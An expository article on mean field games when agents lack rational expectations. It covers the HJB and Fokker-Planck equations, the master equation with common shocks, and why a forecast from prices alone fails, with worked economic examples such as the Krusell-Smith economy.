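# Mean Field Games When Agents Do Not Know the Transition Probabilities

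## What do agents in a mean field game know?

A mean field game is a mathematical model of a very large population of similar decision makers, each of whom responds to the distribution of all the others. For example, when households decide how much to save, their combined savings determine the interest rate, though no single household moves it. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced the name around 2005, by analogy with physics, where a "mean field" replaces the separate forces among many particles. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006) independently developed closely related ideas in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*.

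According to Cardaliaguet and Delarue's *Selected topics in mean field games*, mean field games were meant to simplify the search for Nash equilibria in games with many weakly interacting players. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Finding one directly in a game with a million players would require working out each player's response to 999,999 others. In a mean field game, each player responds only to the distribution of the players.

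In the standard mean field game equations, as Moll and Ryzhik (2025) point out in *Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations*, each agent knows the true probabilities governing its own future, everyone else's, and any random events that affect them all. Economists call this assumption rational expectations. Lasry and Lions (2007), in *Mean field games*, wrote of "rational players" with only limited information about the game. The model doesn't state the assumption separately, so one has to write out the equations to find it.

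### The model

Take $N$ agents, with $N$ large. The state of agent $i$ at time $s$ is a list of $n$ numbers, $X_{i,s}$, such as its wealth and its income. In the simplest version the state moves according to

$$dX_{i,s} = \alpha_{i,s}\,ds + \sqrt{2\nu}\,dB_{i,s}.$$

Over a short time $ds$, the state changes by $\alpha_{i,s}\,ds$, which the agent chooses, plus a random shock from a Brownian motion $B_{i,s}$. The shock is independent of all earlier shocks, and in each direction it is normally distributed with mean zero and variance $2\nu\,ds$, where $\nu$ is a constant.

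Each agent has an independent Brownian motion, so the shocks average out across the population. Suppose that agents starting from some state each have a 30% chance of ending the year in a certain region. Among 100 such agents, the share that ends up there will typically differ from 30% by four or five percentage points. Among a million, it will typically differ by about 0.05 of a point. In the limit of infinitely many agents, the share is exactly 30%, and the population distribution $m$, which gives the share of agents in each state, follows a deterministic path.

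Agents try to make their expected total reward as large as possible. For an agent in state $x$ at time $t$, the best it can achieve is

$$u(x,t) = \max_{\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\int_t^T e^{-\rho(s-t)} R(X_s,\alpha_s,m_s)\,ds + e^{-\rho(T-t)}\,V(X_T,m_T)\right].$$

Here $R$ is the reward per unit of time, $V$ is the final reward at time $T$, $\rho$ is the discount rate, and $u$ is the value function. Agents affect one another only through $m$, which appears in both rewards. Since one agent is too small to move $m$, it takes the path of $m$ as given when it plans.

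To find the value function, compare one moment with the next. Over a short time the agent collects some reward and lands in a slightly different state, whose value it discounts. Expanding the expected later value to first order gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation:

$$\rho u - \partial_t u = \max_{\alpha}\big\{R(x,\alpha,m_t) + \alpha\cdot\nabla u + \nu\Delta u\big\}, \qquad u(x,T)=V(x,m_T).$$

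The equation for the value $u$ resembles the pricing of an asset. The return $\rho u$ must equal the current reward plus the expected rate at which the value changes. The value changes because time passes ($\partial_t u$), the agent chooses to move ($\alpha\cdot\nabla u$), and random shocks move the agent ($\nu\Delta u$). The effect of the shocks depends on the curvature of $u$. At a peak, for example, they lower the agent's expected value because $u$ is lower in every direction. One solves the equation backward in time, from the final reward at $T$.

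The policy $\pi(x,t)$ is the maximising action in state $x$ at time $t$. If moving at velocity $\alpha$ reduces the reward by $|\alpha|^2/2$ and the rest of the reward does not depend on $\alpha$, then $\pi=\nabla u$, so the agent moves in the direction in which its value function $u$ increases fastest.

When all agents follow the policy, the population distribution moves according to the Fokker-Planck equation, which starts from today's distribution $m_0$ and runs forward:

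$$\partial_t m = -\mathrm{div}(\pi m) + \nu\Delta m, \qquad m(x,0)=m_0(x).$$

The first term is the net number of agents that the policy moves into a small region. The second term describes how the population spreads out, like heat through a metal bar.

Neither equation can be solved alone, because the HJB equation contains the whole future path of $m$ and the Fokker-Planck equation contains the policy, which comes from $u$. The natural approach is to guess a path for $m$, solve the HJB equation backward, send the population forward under the resulting policy, and compare the new path with the guess. Huang and colleagues define equilibrium by this loop, requiring that the strategies be optimal against the "mass effect" of the population and together reproduce it. Cardaliaguet (2021), in *A short course on Mean field games*, uses the same loop to prove that a solution exists when, among other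 conditions, the rewards are bounded and vary smoothly enough. He also proves that it is unique if, roughly, agents do not gain from crowding together. Without some such condition there may be several paths, each of which comes true if everybody expects it, so an agent who knew every equation of the model still could not deduce which one would occur. Cardaliaguet and Delarue call this lack of uniqueness typical.

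One of Cardaliaguet's examples has a solution short enough to write down. Many investors want to sell their holdings before a deadline. Selling at speed $v$ costs $\kappa v^2$, holding an inventory $q$ costs $\phi q^2$ per unit of time, and the price falls at $\theta$ times the average speed at which everybody sells. (News also moves the price at random, but it drops out of the optimal selling rule.) Each investor therefore has to forecast how fast the others will sell, because a falling price makes waiting expensive. In equilibrium the average inventory $E(t)$ satisfies

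$$2\kappa E'' + \theta E' - 2\phi E = 0.$$

While the deadline is far off, the average inventory shrinks at the rate $\big(\theta+\sqrt{\theta^2+16\kappa\phi}\big)/4\kappa$. With $\kappa=\phi=1$, the rate is 1 if selling does not move the price ($\theta=0$) and about 1.28 if $\theta=1$. The rate is higher entirely because each investor correctly expects the others to keep selling, and so sells sooner.

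### Where beliefs enter the equations

To locate the assumption about knowledge, it helps to rewrite both equations with the generator, the operator that summarises a process's transition probabilities. Applied to any function $f$ of the state, the generator gives the expected rate at which $f$ changes as the state moves:

$$\mathcal{A}_\pi f(x) = \lim_{h\to 0}\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(X_{t+h})\mid X_t=x]-f(x)}{h} = \pi\cdot\nabla f+\nu\Delta f.$$

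The HJB equation becomes $\rho u-\partial_t u=\max_\alpha\{R+\mathcal{A}_\alpha u\}$.

If the state takes only a few values, the generator is just a table of rates. Suppose that employed workers lose their jobs at a rate of 0.1 a month and unemployed workers find jobs at a rate of 0.4:

$$\mathcal{A}=\begin{pmatrix}-0.1 & 0.1\\ 0.4 & -0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this matrix by the column of values $(u_E,u_U)$ gives the expected change in value for each kind of worker, which is $0.1(u_U-u_E)$ for the employed. Multiplying its transpose, the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, by the column of shares $(m_E,m_U)$ gives the change in the population. The employed share follows $dm_E/dt=-0.1\,m_E+0.4\,m_U$, so employment settles at 80%.

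For a continuous state, the adjoint $\mathcal{A}^*$ replaces the transpose. It satisfies $\int(\mathcal{A}f)\,m\,dx=\int f\,(\mathcal{A}^*m)\,dx$ for every suitable $f$. Cardaliaguet derives the Fokker-Planck equation from this relation. The population average of $f$ changes at the rate $\int(\mathcal{A}_\pi f)\,m\,dx$. Integration by parts moves the derivatives from $f$ onto $m$, giving $\int f\,(\mathcal{A}_\pi^*m)\,dx$ with $\mathcal{A}_\pi^*m=-\mathrm{div}(\pi m)+\nu\Delta m$. Because this holds for every suitable $f$, the distribution must satisfy $\partial_t m=\mathcal{A}_\pi^*m$.

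The same operator appears in the HJB equation and, as its adjoint, in the Fokker-Planck equation. Moll and Ryzhik show that this match depends on what agents believe and does not follow from calculus alone. The operator in the HJB equation describes where the agent expects to go, while the one in the Fokker-Planck equation describes where agents actually go, whatever they believe. If unemployed workers believe that they will find jobs at a rate of 0.2 when the true rate is 0.4, they base their decisions on the false rate, but the population still evolves according to the true rate.

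Beliefs about everybody else enter through $m$. Moll and Ryzhik let an agent at time $t$ predict the population with its own perceived law of motion,

$$\partial_s\widehat m=\mathcal{B}^*\widehat m,\qquad s\ge t,$$

which starts from the actual distribution at $t$. The generator $\mathcal{B}$ is the one the agent attributes to the others. Rational expectations is the condition $\mathcal{B}=\mathcal{A}_\pi$. Under this condition the predicted distribution equals the actual one at every later date, and the system collapses to the two standard equations. If the condition fails, the adjoint relation breaks even for agents who understand their own state perfectly. They plan against a population path that will not occur, and abandon the plan as events overtake it. The policy inside their HJB equation is then the planned one, and the policy inside the Fokker-Planck equation is the one they end up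 following.

Cardaliaguet makes the assumption in a single line of his derivation. He begins with a path $m$ that he calls "the anticipation made by the agents", works out the actual path $\widetilde m$ that results from their choices, and sets $\widetilde m=m$ on the ground that anticipations should be correct at equilibrium. Moll and Ryzhik say that every mean field game model they know of in the mathematical literature makes the same assumption without stating it.

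The model so far has no shocks that hit all agents at once, so the assumption amounts to perfect foresight of the population. Because the path of $m$ is not random, an agent who assigns it the right probabilities knows the path exactly at every future date, and only the agent's own shocks remain uncertain. To work out the path, an agent would need today's distribution and the policy of agents in every other state, so it would have to understand their rewards as well as its own.

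Once an agent has worked out the population's path, it no longer needs to observe the other agents, though it still has to predict their behavior to work out that path. Huang and colleagues valued the approach because agents can act on their own state and some statistics about the population, without tracking individuals.

### Rational expectations

The assumption comes from economics. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, proposed that expectations are "essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory", meaning that, given the same information, firms' subjective probability distributions tend to centre on the objective distributions the theory implies.

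Muth's example is a good that nobody can store and that takes one period to produce. A crop will serve. Measure everything as a deviation from its normal level, and let demand be $-\beta p$ and supply $\gamma p^e+u$, where $p$ is the price, $p^e$ is the price that farmers expected when they planted, and $u$ is a shock such as the weather. Supply equals demand when

$$p=-\frac{\gamma p^e+u}{\beta}.$$

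When farmers expect high prices, they plant more, which lowers actual prices. If $\beta=\gamma$ and farmers all expect a price one unit above normal, the actual price will on average be one unit below normal. When the weather shock averages zero, the only expectation that is correct on average is the normal price, $p^e=0$. Muth argues that we should expect this outcome because, if the theory predicted prices much better than firms did, someone who knew the theory could profit by speculating, running a firm, or selling forecasts. These opportunities disappear once the firms' aggregate expectation matches the theory's prediction.

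Muth noted that his rational expectations hypothesis does not imply that entrepreneurs work through a system of equations, predict perfectly, or all agree. Individual errors matter little to his theory unless they are strongly correlated. A mean field game with rational expectations is stricter because each individual agent must have the correct distribution.

That stricter, dynamic form goes back to Lucas and Prescott (1971), in *Investment Under Uncertainty*, who studied an industry of many small firms that invest while demand shifts at random. The price a firm anticipates for a future date depends on the demand shocks up to that date. Rational expectations requires the actual price to depend on those shocks in the same way, so that firms "know the true distribution of prices for all future periods". Lucas and Prescott thus applied Muth's definition to whole distributions, whereas he had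 applied it only to linear models, where only averages matter.

Lucas and Prescott chose this assumption because they were dissatisfied with the usual alternative, which made forecasts a fixed function of past prices. Under such a rule, they argued, forecasts and actual prices would almost always have different distributions, and the difference would be "persistent, costly to forecasters, and readily correctible". The assumption is also practical, since the model implies the expectations and economists need not measure them. Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, attributes much of its rapid spread to making theories "operational", meaning that economists could compute them, fit them to data and use them to predict the effects of a new policy. Lucas and Prescott acknowledged that they were giving up, in advance, any hope of explaining how firms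 turn information into forecasts.

They also argued that if demand really follows a regular random process, rational expectations is more plausible than any simple rule based on past prices. This is a reasonable defence for their industry, because two numbers, the capital stock and the state of demand, describe its condition at any time. The defence is much weaker when the condition of the economy is an entire distribution, which is the case Moll has in mind. The worry predates the term "rational expectations", and Moll quotes the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1935 objected to perfect foresight because of "the improbably high demands placed on the intellectual capacity of economic agents".

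Rational expectations is a separate assumption from rationality. In economics, an agent is rational if it maximises some objective given its beliefs. A farmer who plants the most profitable amount for a badly mistaken price forecast is rational in this sense but does not have rational expectations. Usage varies, though, and a text on the teaching site QuantEcon counts individual optimisation as the first component of rational expectations. Moll and Ryzhik keep the two apart and relax only the assumption about beliefs. They suggest that "model-consistent expectations", a phrase they credit to Herbert Simon, would have been a better name.

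Nash equilibrium requires each agent's strategy to be a best response to the others' strategies. In a one-shot game this involves no forecast of the future. In a game that unfolds over time, a best response to everything the others will ever do is what an agent with correct beliefs would choose, but Nash equilibrium and correct beliefs can still differ. If one asks for consistency only at the present moment, agents can respond optimally to today's distribution, given their expectations, while being wrong about next year's. Correct beliefs also don't guarantee a Nash equilibrium, because agents who foresaw the population perfectly might still be following a planner's instructions that none of them would choose alone.

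### When only a few numbers matter

In many applications, agents' rewards depend on the distribution $m$ only through a few numbers, $p=P^*(m)$, so that $R(x,\alpha,m)=\widetilde R(x,\alpha,p)$. Moll and Ryzhik call this a low-dimensional coupling. In the trading game above, the only such number is the average speed of selling. In economics the numbers are usually prices, which the distribution determines because supply must equal demand. Moll also includes "price-like" quantities such as the chance of finding a job.

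The standard example is an economy that Per Krusell and Anthony Smith published in 1998. Moll and Ryzhik set it out in continuous time. A household's state is its wealth $a$ and its income $y$, which one can think of as the amount of effective labour it supplies:

$$da=(r_t a+w_t y-c)\,dt,\qquad dy=\mu(y)\,dt+\sqrt{2\nu}\,dB.$$

The household earns interest at rate $r_t$ on its wealth and a wage $w_t$ on its labour, and spends $c$ on consumption. Its labour income drifts and fluctuates at random, independently of other households'. It cannot go into debt ($a\ge 0$), so it saves in good times as protection against bad ones. Consumption yields a reward of $c^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, where a larger $\gamma$ means a stronger dislike of uneven consumption. The HJB equation is

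$$\rho u-\partial_t u=\max_c\Big\{\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}+(r_ta+w_ty-c)\,\partial_a u+\mu(y)\,\partial_y u+\nu\,\partial_{yy}u\Big\},$$

and away from the debt limit the household consumes up to the point where $c^{-\gamma}=\partial_a u$, that is, where a little more consumption is worth as much as a little more wealth.

Firms combine total wealth $K$, which serves as capital, with total labour $L$ to produce $e^z\sqrt{KL}$, where $z$ is the logarithm of productivity. Competition sets each price equal to what one more unit of capital or labour would produce:

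$$r=\tfrac12 e^z\sqrt{L/K},\qquad w=\tfrac12 e^z\sqrt{K/L}.$$

With $z=0$, $L=1$ and $K=25$, the interest rate is 10% and the wage is 2.5. If households save until $K=36$, the interest rate falls to about 8.3% and the wage rises to 3. A 10% rise in productivity raises both by 10%. Moll's discrete-time version subtracts capital's depreciation rate from the interest rate.

A household in this economy needs to forecast only the interest rate $r$ and the wage $w$, but to do so correctly under rational expectations, it must forecast the whole distribution of households. Current prices are not enough to compute future ones. Next year's interest rate depends on next year's total wealth, which depends on how much everyone saves in the meantime. Poor households close to the debt limit save differently from rich ones, so two economies with the same total wealth today, but divided differently, will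 generally have different totals next year.

If productivity is constant, they can at least do this once and for all, since the distribution follows a single predictable path. In Krusell and Smith's economy, productivity is random and changes for every household at the same time. Because saving responds to productivity, the distribution becomes random too, and the value function must take the entire distribution as an argument. This value function solves the master equation.

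## Why do common shocks force agents to forecast the whole population?

The individual shocks in the basic model average out, as when a million households each toss their own coin. A common shock, such as a fall in productivity, is like one toss shared by all of them, so adding more households does not make the outcome easier to predict.

### How the population becomes random

Moll and Ryzhik add a variable $Z_t$ that is the same for everyone and moves according to

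$$dZ_t=\sqrt{2\beta}\,dW_t,$$

where $W$ is a single Brownian motion for the whole population and $\beta$ sets the size of the shocks. $Z$ enters every agent's reward, which becomes $R(x,z,\alpha,m)$. In Krusell and Smith's economy, $Z$ is the logarithm of productivity. Each agent's own state moves as before, through its action and its own independent shock.

$Z$ affects the population through what agents do. Households save a different amount in a boom than in a slump, so the policy depends on $Z$, and so does the generator:

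$$\partial_t m_t=\mathcal{A}^*_{\pi,Z_t}m_t.$$

For any one path of $Z$, this is the ordinary Fokker-Planck equation. Each path of $Z$ leads to a different population, though, and nobody knows in advance which path will occur, so $m_t$ is now random. (If $Z$ only added the same amount to everyone's reward whatever they did, nobody would act differently and the population would stay on one path.)

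Mathematicians more often put the common shock directly into the agents' states:

$$dX_{i,s}=\alpha_{i,s}\,ds+\sqrt{2\nu}\,dB_{i,s}+\sqrt{2\beta}\,dW_s.$$

Here each shock pushes the whole population in the same direction at once. Cardaliaguet, Delarue and colleagues (2015) use this version in *The master equation and the convergence problem in mean field games*. Moll and Ryzhik's version is a special case in which all agents share $Z$ as an extra state coordinate. It is easier to handle and, according to Moll and Ryzhik, covers all the typical applications in macroeconomics. Bertucci and Meynard (2024), in *A study of common noise in mean field games*, also model the common shock as an additional variable.

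Without common shocks, the value function $u(x,t)$ did not need to mention the population, because the date already determined it. With common shocks, the date is not enough, and neither is the date together with today's $Z$. Productivity can be at its normal level after a long boom or after a long slump, and households will own different amounts of wealth in the two cases. An agent's prospects depend on which of these populations it lives in, so its value function becomes

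$$U(x,z,m,t).$$

Computing a separate value function for each history of shocks could keep $m$ out of the value function, but there are too many histories. If $Z$ goes up or down once a year, there are about a million possible histories after 20 years and about $10^{15}$ after 50. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) notes that, in principle, the coupled pair of equations would need its own solution for every realisation of the common shock. These solutions also depend on one another, because an agent deciding today has to average over all the histories that might follow. Cardaliaguet and colleagues write the problem in this form. Both $u$ and $m$ are then random, and the HJB equation gains an extra unknown that keeps today's value from depending on future shocks.

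An agent can forget the history if the value function includes $m$, because any two histories that lead to the same $m$ and $z$ at the same date have the same possible futures with the same probabilities.

### Differentiating with respect to a population

An equation for $U$ has to describe how $U$ changes when the population changes. If there are only finitely many individual states, $m$ is a list of shares $(m_1,\dots,m_J)$ and the ordinary partial derivatives $\partial U/\partial m_j$ do the job. For a continuous distribution, Cardaliaguet and colleagues define the derivative by mixing a small fraction $s$ of another distribution $m'$ into $m$:

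$$\lim_{s\to 0^+}\frac{U((1-s)m+s\,m')-U(m)}{s}=\int\frac{\delta U}{\delta m}(m,y)\,\big(m'(y)-m(y)\big)\,dy.$$

The function $\frac{\delta U}{\delta m}(m,y)$ measures how $U$ responds to having slightly more agents in state $y$. Since the shares must add up to one, extra agents in one state must come from other states, so only differences in the function's values between states matter. Moving a small fraction $s$ of the population from $y_1$ to $y_2$ changes $U$ by about $s\left[\frac{\delta U}{\delta m}(m,y_2)-\frac{\delta U}{\delta m}(m,y_1)\right]$.

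Prices have such derivatives too. In the Krusell-Smith economy the interest rate is $r=\frac12e^z\sqrt{L/K}$, where $K$ is total wealth. For households with average labour income, the derivative of $r$ at wealth $a$ is

$$\frac{\delta r}{\delta m}(a)=-\frac{r}{2K}(a-K).$$

With $r=10\%$ and $K=25$, this equals $-0.002\,(a-25)$. If 1% of households move from no wealth to 50, the interest rate changes by about $0.01\times(-0.1)=-0.001$, falling from 10% to about 9.9%.

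Each agent can ignore its own effect on $m$, but the master equation has to include the combined effect of all agents' movements.

### The master equation

The master equation is the HJB equation with two more sources of change in the value, the common shock and the population:

$$\rho U-\partial_tU=\max_\alpha\big\{R(x,z,\alpha,m)+\alpha\cdot\nabla_xU+\nu\Delta_xU\big\}+\beta\Delta_zU+\int\frac{\delta U}{\delta m}(x,z,m,t;y)\,\big[\mathcal{A}^*_{\pi,z}m\big](y)\,dy,$$

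with the final condition $U(x,z,m,T)=V(x,z,m)$.

The expression in braces is the old HJB equation. The term $\beta\Delta_zU$ is the effect of random movements in $Z$ and has the same form as $\nu\Delta_xU$, the effect of the agent's own shocks. The integral comes from the chain rule. The share of agents at $y$ changes at the rate $[\mathcal{A}^*_{\pi,z}m](y)$, the derivative gives the effect of that change on this agent's value, and the integral adds up the effects over all states $y$.

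Using the adjoint relation, one can also write the integral as

$$\int\Big(\pi(y,z,m,t)\cdot\nabla_y\frac{\delta U}{\delta m}+\nu\Delta_y\frac{\delta U}{\delta m}\Big)\,m(y)\,dy.$$

This is the average, over all the other agents, of how much each one's expected movement changes the value of the agent at $x$.

Rational expectations enters through the policy $\pi$ in this last term, which is the policy the other agents actually follow. An agent at $y$ chooses the action that maximises its own version of the expression in braces, so $\pi$ comes from the same function $U$. The equation for the value at state $x$ therefore contains the slope of $U$ at every other state $y$, whereas an ordinary HJB equation involves only the value function near $x$.

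The equation contains no second derivative with respect to $m$, because in Moll and Ryzhik's version the population moves smoothly even though $Z$ jitters. When the common shock pushes the states directly, the whole population jitters too. The master equation in Cardaliaguet and colleagues therefore has second derivatives with respect to $m$, plus a term that accounts for the same shock moving both the agent and the population.

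In discrete time, the master equation is a Bellman equation, which splits the total reward into today's reward and the discounted value of tomorrow's position:

$$U_t(x,z,m)=\max_\alpha\Big\{R(x,z,\alpha,m)+e^{-\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\big[U_{t+1}(x',z',m')\mid x,z,m\big]\Big\}.$$

The two versions correspond term by term. Here $\mathcal{T}_x$ and $\mathcal{T}_z$ are the transition probabilities of the agent's state and of the common shock, and $\mathbf{A}_{\pi,z}$ is the matrix of transition probabilities between individual states under the policy $\pi$.

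| What changes | Continuous time | Discrete time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own state | $\alpha\cdot\nabla_xU+\nu\Delta_xU$ | $x'\sim\mathcal{T}_x(\cdot\mid x,z,\alpha,m)$ |
| The common shock | $\beta\Delta_zU$ | $z'\sim\mathcal{T}_z(\cdot\mid z)$ |
| The population | $\int\frac{\delta U}{\delta m}\,[\mathcal{A}^*_{\pi,z}m]\,dy$ | $m'=\mathbf{A}_{\pi,z}^{\mathsf T}m$ |

The discrete version needs no derivative with respect to the population, because next period's distribution goes straight into next period's value function.

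Cardaliaguet and colleagues proved that the master equation has exactly one smooth solution, $U$, when the states are periodic (an agent that leaves on one side returns on the other), the rewards are smooth enough and agents dislike crowding. In the game with $N$ players, each player's value depends on the states of all $N$. If the players are interchangeable, it depends only on the player's own state and the distribution of the others. They also proved that these values approach $U$ as $N$ grows, with an average error of at most a constant divided by $N$. In the limit, observing every other player individually gives a player no advantage over knowing only the distribution.

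### How large the problem is

The obvious way to solve the equation on a computer is to choose a grid of values for each argument and compute $U$ at every combination. The usual first step, described in *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is to let income and wealth take finitely many values, so that the distribution becomes a list of shares.

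With 100 levels of wealth and two levels of income, there are 200 individual states, and the population is a list of 200 shares. The shares add up to one, so 199 of them are free. With 10 grid points for each free share, the distribution alone needs $10^{199}$ grid points. Including 10 values of $Z$ and the agent's own 200 states multiplies this number by 2,000.

Most of these grid points are impossible because their shares add up to more than one. But the method is impractical even without them. If shares vary in steps of 0.1%, there are still about $10^{232}$ possible distributions over 200 states.

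Mathematicians call this rapid growth the curse of dimensionality. In its original continuous form, the distribution is infinite-dimensional, and the master equation is nicknamed the "Monster equation". Practical solvers avoid the full grid by approximating $U$, for example with neural networks.

Moll points out that the distribution itself is easy to compute. Given a policy and today's shock, one matrix multiplication gives next year's distribution, so a computer can quickly follow the population along a simulated history. The difficulty arises when the distribution enters agents' expectations, because an agent then has to know how good its position would be in every population that might arise, including the many that never will.

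### Why prices are not enough

In many of these models, agents care about the population only because it determines a few prices, $p=P^*(m,z)$. Moll and Ryzhik show that this doesn't make their problem any smaller under rational expectations. The reward becomes $\widetilde R(x,z,\alpha,P^*(m,z))$, but the rest of the master equation stays the same.

Agents have to forecast the whole population because prices generally lack the Markov property, meaning that today's prices don't contain all the information useful for predicting future prices. Many different populations produce the same prices today but different prices tomorrow. The Bellman equation relies on the Markov property because the value of tomorrow's position has to be a function of the state the agent carries over from today. The pair $(m,z)$ has this property, since today's population and shock determine tomorrow's population, and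 today's shock determines the probabilities of tomorrow's shock.

A small example shows why common shocks force agents to forecast the whole population. Each agent is in state 0, 1 or 2, and the price is the population mean. A shock strikes overnight, after today's price has formed. A bad shock moves every agent at 2 down to 1, a good shock moves every agent at 0 up to 1, and each has probability one half. Agents take no actions and receive the square root of the price as their reward. The example compares population A, with half its agents at 0 and half at 2, with population B, in which every agent is at 1.

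| | Shares at 0, 1, 2 | Price today | Price after a bad shock | Price after a good shock | Expected reward tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | ½, 0, ½ | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.966 |
| Population B | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 0.966 is the average of $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.707$ and $\sqrt{1.5}\approx1.225$. Both populations have a price of 1 today, so any forecast based on today's price alone would be the same for both and wrong for at least one.

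The average price tomorrow is 1 in both cases, so the expected rewards differ only because the square root penalises variation. If the bad shock had probability 0.6, the average would also differ, at 0.9 for A and 1 for B.

The same thing happens within a single history. From population A, the first shock sends the price to 0.5 or 1.5. The price stays there until the first shock of the opposite kind, which returns it to 1. By then everybody is at 1, and the price never moves again. So the price is 1 both at the start, when it is certain to change, and after it returns, when it is certain not to.

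This example is a case of a model without actions that Moll and Ryzhik use for the same purpose. Agents in the model only compute the expected value of a stream of rewards that depend on prices. This still requires a Bellman equation that includes the whole distribution, so the difficulty comes entirely from forecasting.

But past prices can help. Anyone who saw the price rise from 0.5 to 1 can deduce that a good shock has just emptied state 0. With nobody at 0 and a mean of 1, nobody can be at 2 either, so the population must be B. Moll compares this to a hidden Markov model, in which an observer sees only a signal that depends on an underlying state. Here the distribution is the hidden state and prices are the signal.

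Yang and colleagues make this point more generally. Under certain conditions (roughly, that prices fluctuate in a statistically stable way and that the underlying shocks can be recovered from them), agents can forecast rationally from the complete history of prices without seeing the distribution. So agents must either forecast the population or use a price history long enough to replace it. In general that history has to be infinitely long, so the agent's problem is no smaller. The agent also still needs the correct probabilities of future prices given that history, which it would have to derive from the full model or estimate from a great deal of data. If agents hold simple beliefs about prices instead, their problem becomes small, but their expectations are no longer rational.

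### What agents must know about each other

Without common shocks, an agent needs to know the others' policies only along a single path. With them, it needs the policy $\pi(y,z,m,t)$ for every shock and every population that might arise to evaluate the integral in the master equation, because the others adjust their behaviour to conditions. Moll considers an economy with 100,000 individual states. The matrix of transitions between them has ten billion entries, most of them presumably zero, and agents with rational expectations know all of it for every population and every shock.

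The other agents' policies depend in turn on what they expect everybody else to do. Moll and Ryzhik therefore say that the master equation assumes common knowledge, meaning that all agents know each other's strategies, all know that they all know them, and so on without end.

To choose a best response, an agent needs only a correct forecast of what the others will do, whatever its source. Common knowledge matters when agents must work out the forecast by reasoning. An agent who suspects that the others expect something different, or that they suspect this of each other, can't deduce their behaviour from the model's equations.

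Moll and Ryzhik conclude from this that the policy derived from the master equation is optimal for an individual only if the others also have rational expectations and everyone knows that they do. Without this "social compact", they write, solving the equation is suboptimal and "may even be harmful". They acknowledge that Nash equilibrium often raises the same issue, but they consider this case special because finding the equilibrium takes an enormous amount of computation, which some agents may be unable to carry out.

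Suppose Muth's farmers keep expecting a price one unit above normal, so that the actual price averages one unit below normal. A farmer who instead works out the rational expectations equilibrium will forecast the normal price. That forecast is one unit too high, so the farmer will plant too much, but it is still better than the other farmers' forecast, which is two units too high. A farmer who knows no theory and averages past prices will eventually forecast about one unit below normal, which is correct.

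I don't think the argument makes the problem any smaller, though. An agent who knows that the others follow some cruder policy $\tilde\pi$ should replace $\mathcal{A}_{\pi,z}$ by $\mathcal{A}_{\tilde\pi,z}$ in the last term of the master equation. Future prices will still depend on the present distribution, so in general the agent's value function still has $m$ as an argument. The agent can, however, take $\tilde\pi$ as given, so it does not have to derive everybody's behaviour from its own value function.

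### When the distribution drops out

In some models, a few numbers can replace the distribution without loss of accuracy. The simplest have very few individual states. If workers are either employed or unemployed, the employment rate describes the whole population, and the master equation is an ordinary equation with one extra variable.

Another case is the representative-agent model, in which all households are identical, so total wealth $K$ fully describes the distribution. Economists solve such models with a device called "big K, little k". The household's value function depends on both its own wealth $k$ and the economy's wealth $K$. The household chooses $k$ and takes the path of $K$ as given, and in equilibrium the two are equal. Moll credits Thomas Sargent with the observation that the master equation extends this device by replacing $K$ with a whole distribution.

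Agents also do not need to forecast the distribution if it has no effect on prices, as in a small country whose residents and firms can borrow and lend freely at a world interest rate. In the Krusell-Smith production model, the wage times the interest rate always equals $e^{2z}/4$, so the world interest rate and domestic productivity determine the wage, whoever owns the country's wealth.

The most useful case is the one in which decision rules are linear in wealth. Suppose that every household with wealth $a$ today will have

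$$a'=\kappa a+b$$

next year, where $\kappa$ is the same for everyone, and $\kappa$ and $b$ may depend on productivity and total wealth. Averaging over households gives $K'=\kappa K+b$. Next year's total depends on this year's total and on nothing else about the distribution. If prices depend only on $K$, $z$ and a constant labour supply, households can forecast them from $K$ and $z$ alone. The intercept $b$ can even vary with income, as long as the distribution of income stays the same over time.

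The selling game from the previous section has this linear structure. Each investor's best selling speed is a linear function of its own inventory, so the average inventory $E$ determines the average speed, regardless of how the holdings are spread across investors.

In the Krusell-Smith economy, today's prices depend only on totals because households do not choose their hours. If they did, rich and poor households would generally choose differently, and even today's wage would depend on the whole distribution. Next year's totals generally do depend on the whole distribution unless households' decision rules are linear, and Moll quotes the economist José-Víctor Ríos-Rull, who calls linear decision rules "not the usual case".

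A limit on debt is enough to make saving nonlinear in wealth. Suppose that in a bad year every household would like to reduce its wealth by 2, but wealth cannot fall below zero. If every household starts with 25, average wealth falls from 25 to 23. If half start with nothing and half with 50, only the rich half can reduce its wealth, and the average falls to 24. With $z=0$ and $L=1$ the following year, the interest rate is 10.4% in the equal economy and 10.2% in the unequal one, although average wealth and both prices were identical the year before. The further the saving rules of poor and rich households are from a single straight line, the larger the error in a forecast based on average wealth alone.

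## Can the full forecasting problem be solved?

Economists can't compute a solution on a grid covering every possible population, but they don't need to. Some methods remove the risk in future prices, so agents have almost nothing uncertain to forecast. Others keep the risk and look for an accurate solution only at the populations that the economy is likely to reach. How well these methods work matters for the assumption of rational expectations, because Moll argues against it on the grounds that households can't plausibly be solving a problem that specialists struggle to solve with computers.

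### Removing the risk

The method that takes the least computation starts from an economy in which productivity is constant and nobody expects it to change. Productivity then falls once, by surprise, and everyone immediately knows the whole path of its recovery. Economists call this an "MIT shock". No common randomness remains after the surprise, so the population follows a single path, and agents need only the HJB and Fokker-Planck equations of the model without common shocks.

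Linearisation gives a similar result. It approximates the effect of aggregate conditions on decisions and prices with a straight line around the steady state. Households can still respond non-linearly to their own wealth, for example near the debt limit. But because aggregate effects are linear, a household's decision depends on the average future price and not on how much the price might vary, a property called certainty equivalence.

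Moll notes that Timo Boppart and colleagues showed in 2018 how closely the two methods are connected. In a linear model, the effect of many shocks is the sum of their separate effects. If a fall in productivity lowers the interest rate by 0.10 percentage points at once and leaves it 0.06 points lower a year later, then two such falls in consecutive years leave it 0.16 points lower in the second year. The response to one small MIT shock is therefore enough to simulate any history of shocks. Adrien Auclert and colleagues built a fast method on this idea in 2021, and it has become the usual way to solve these models.

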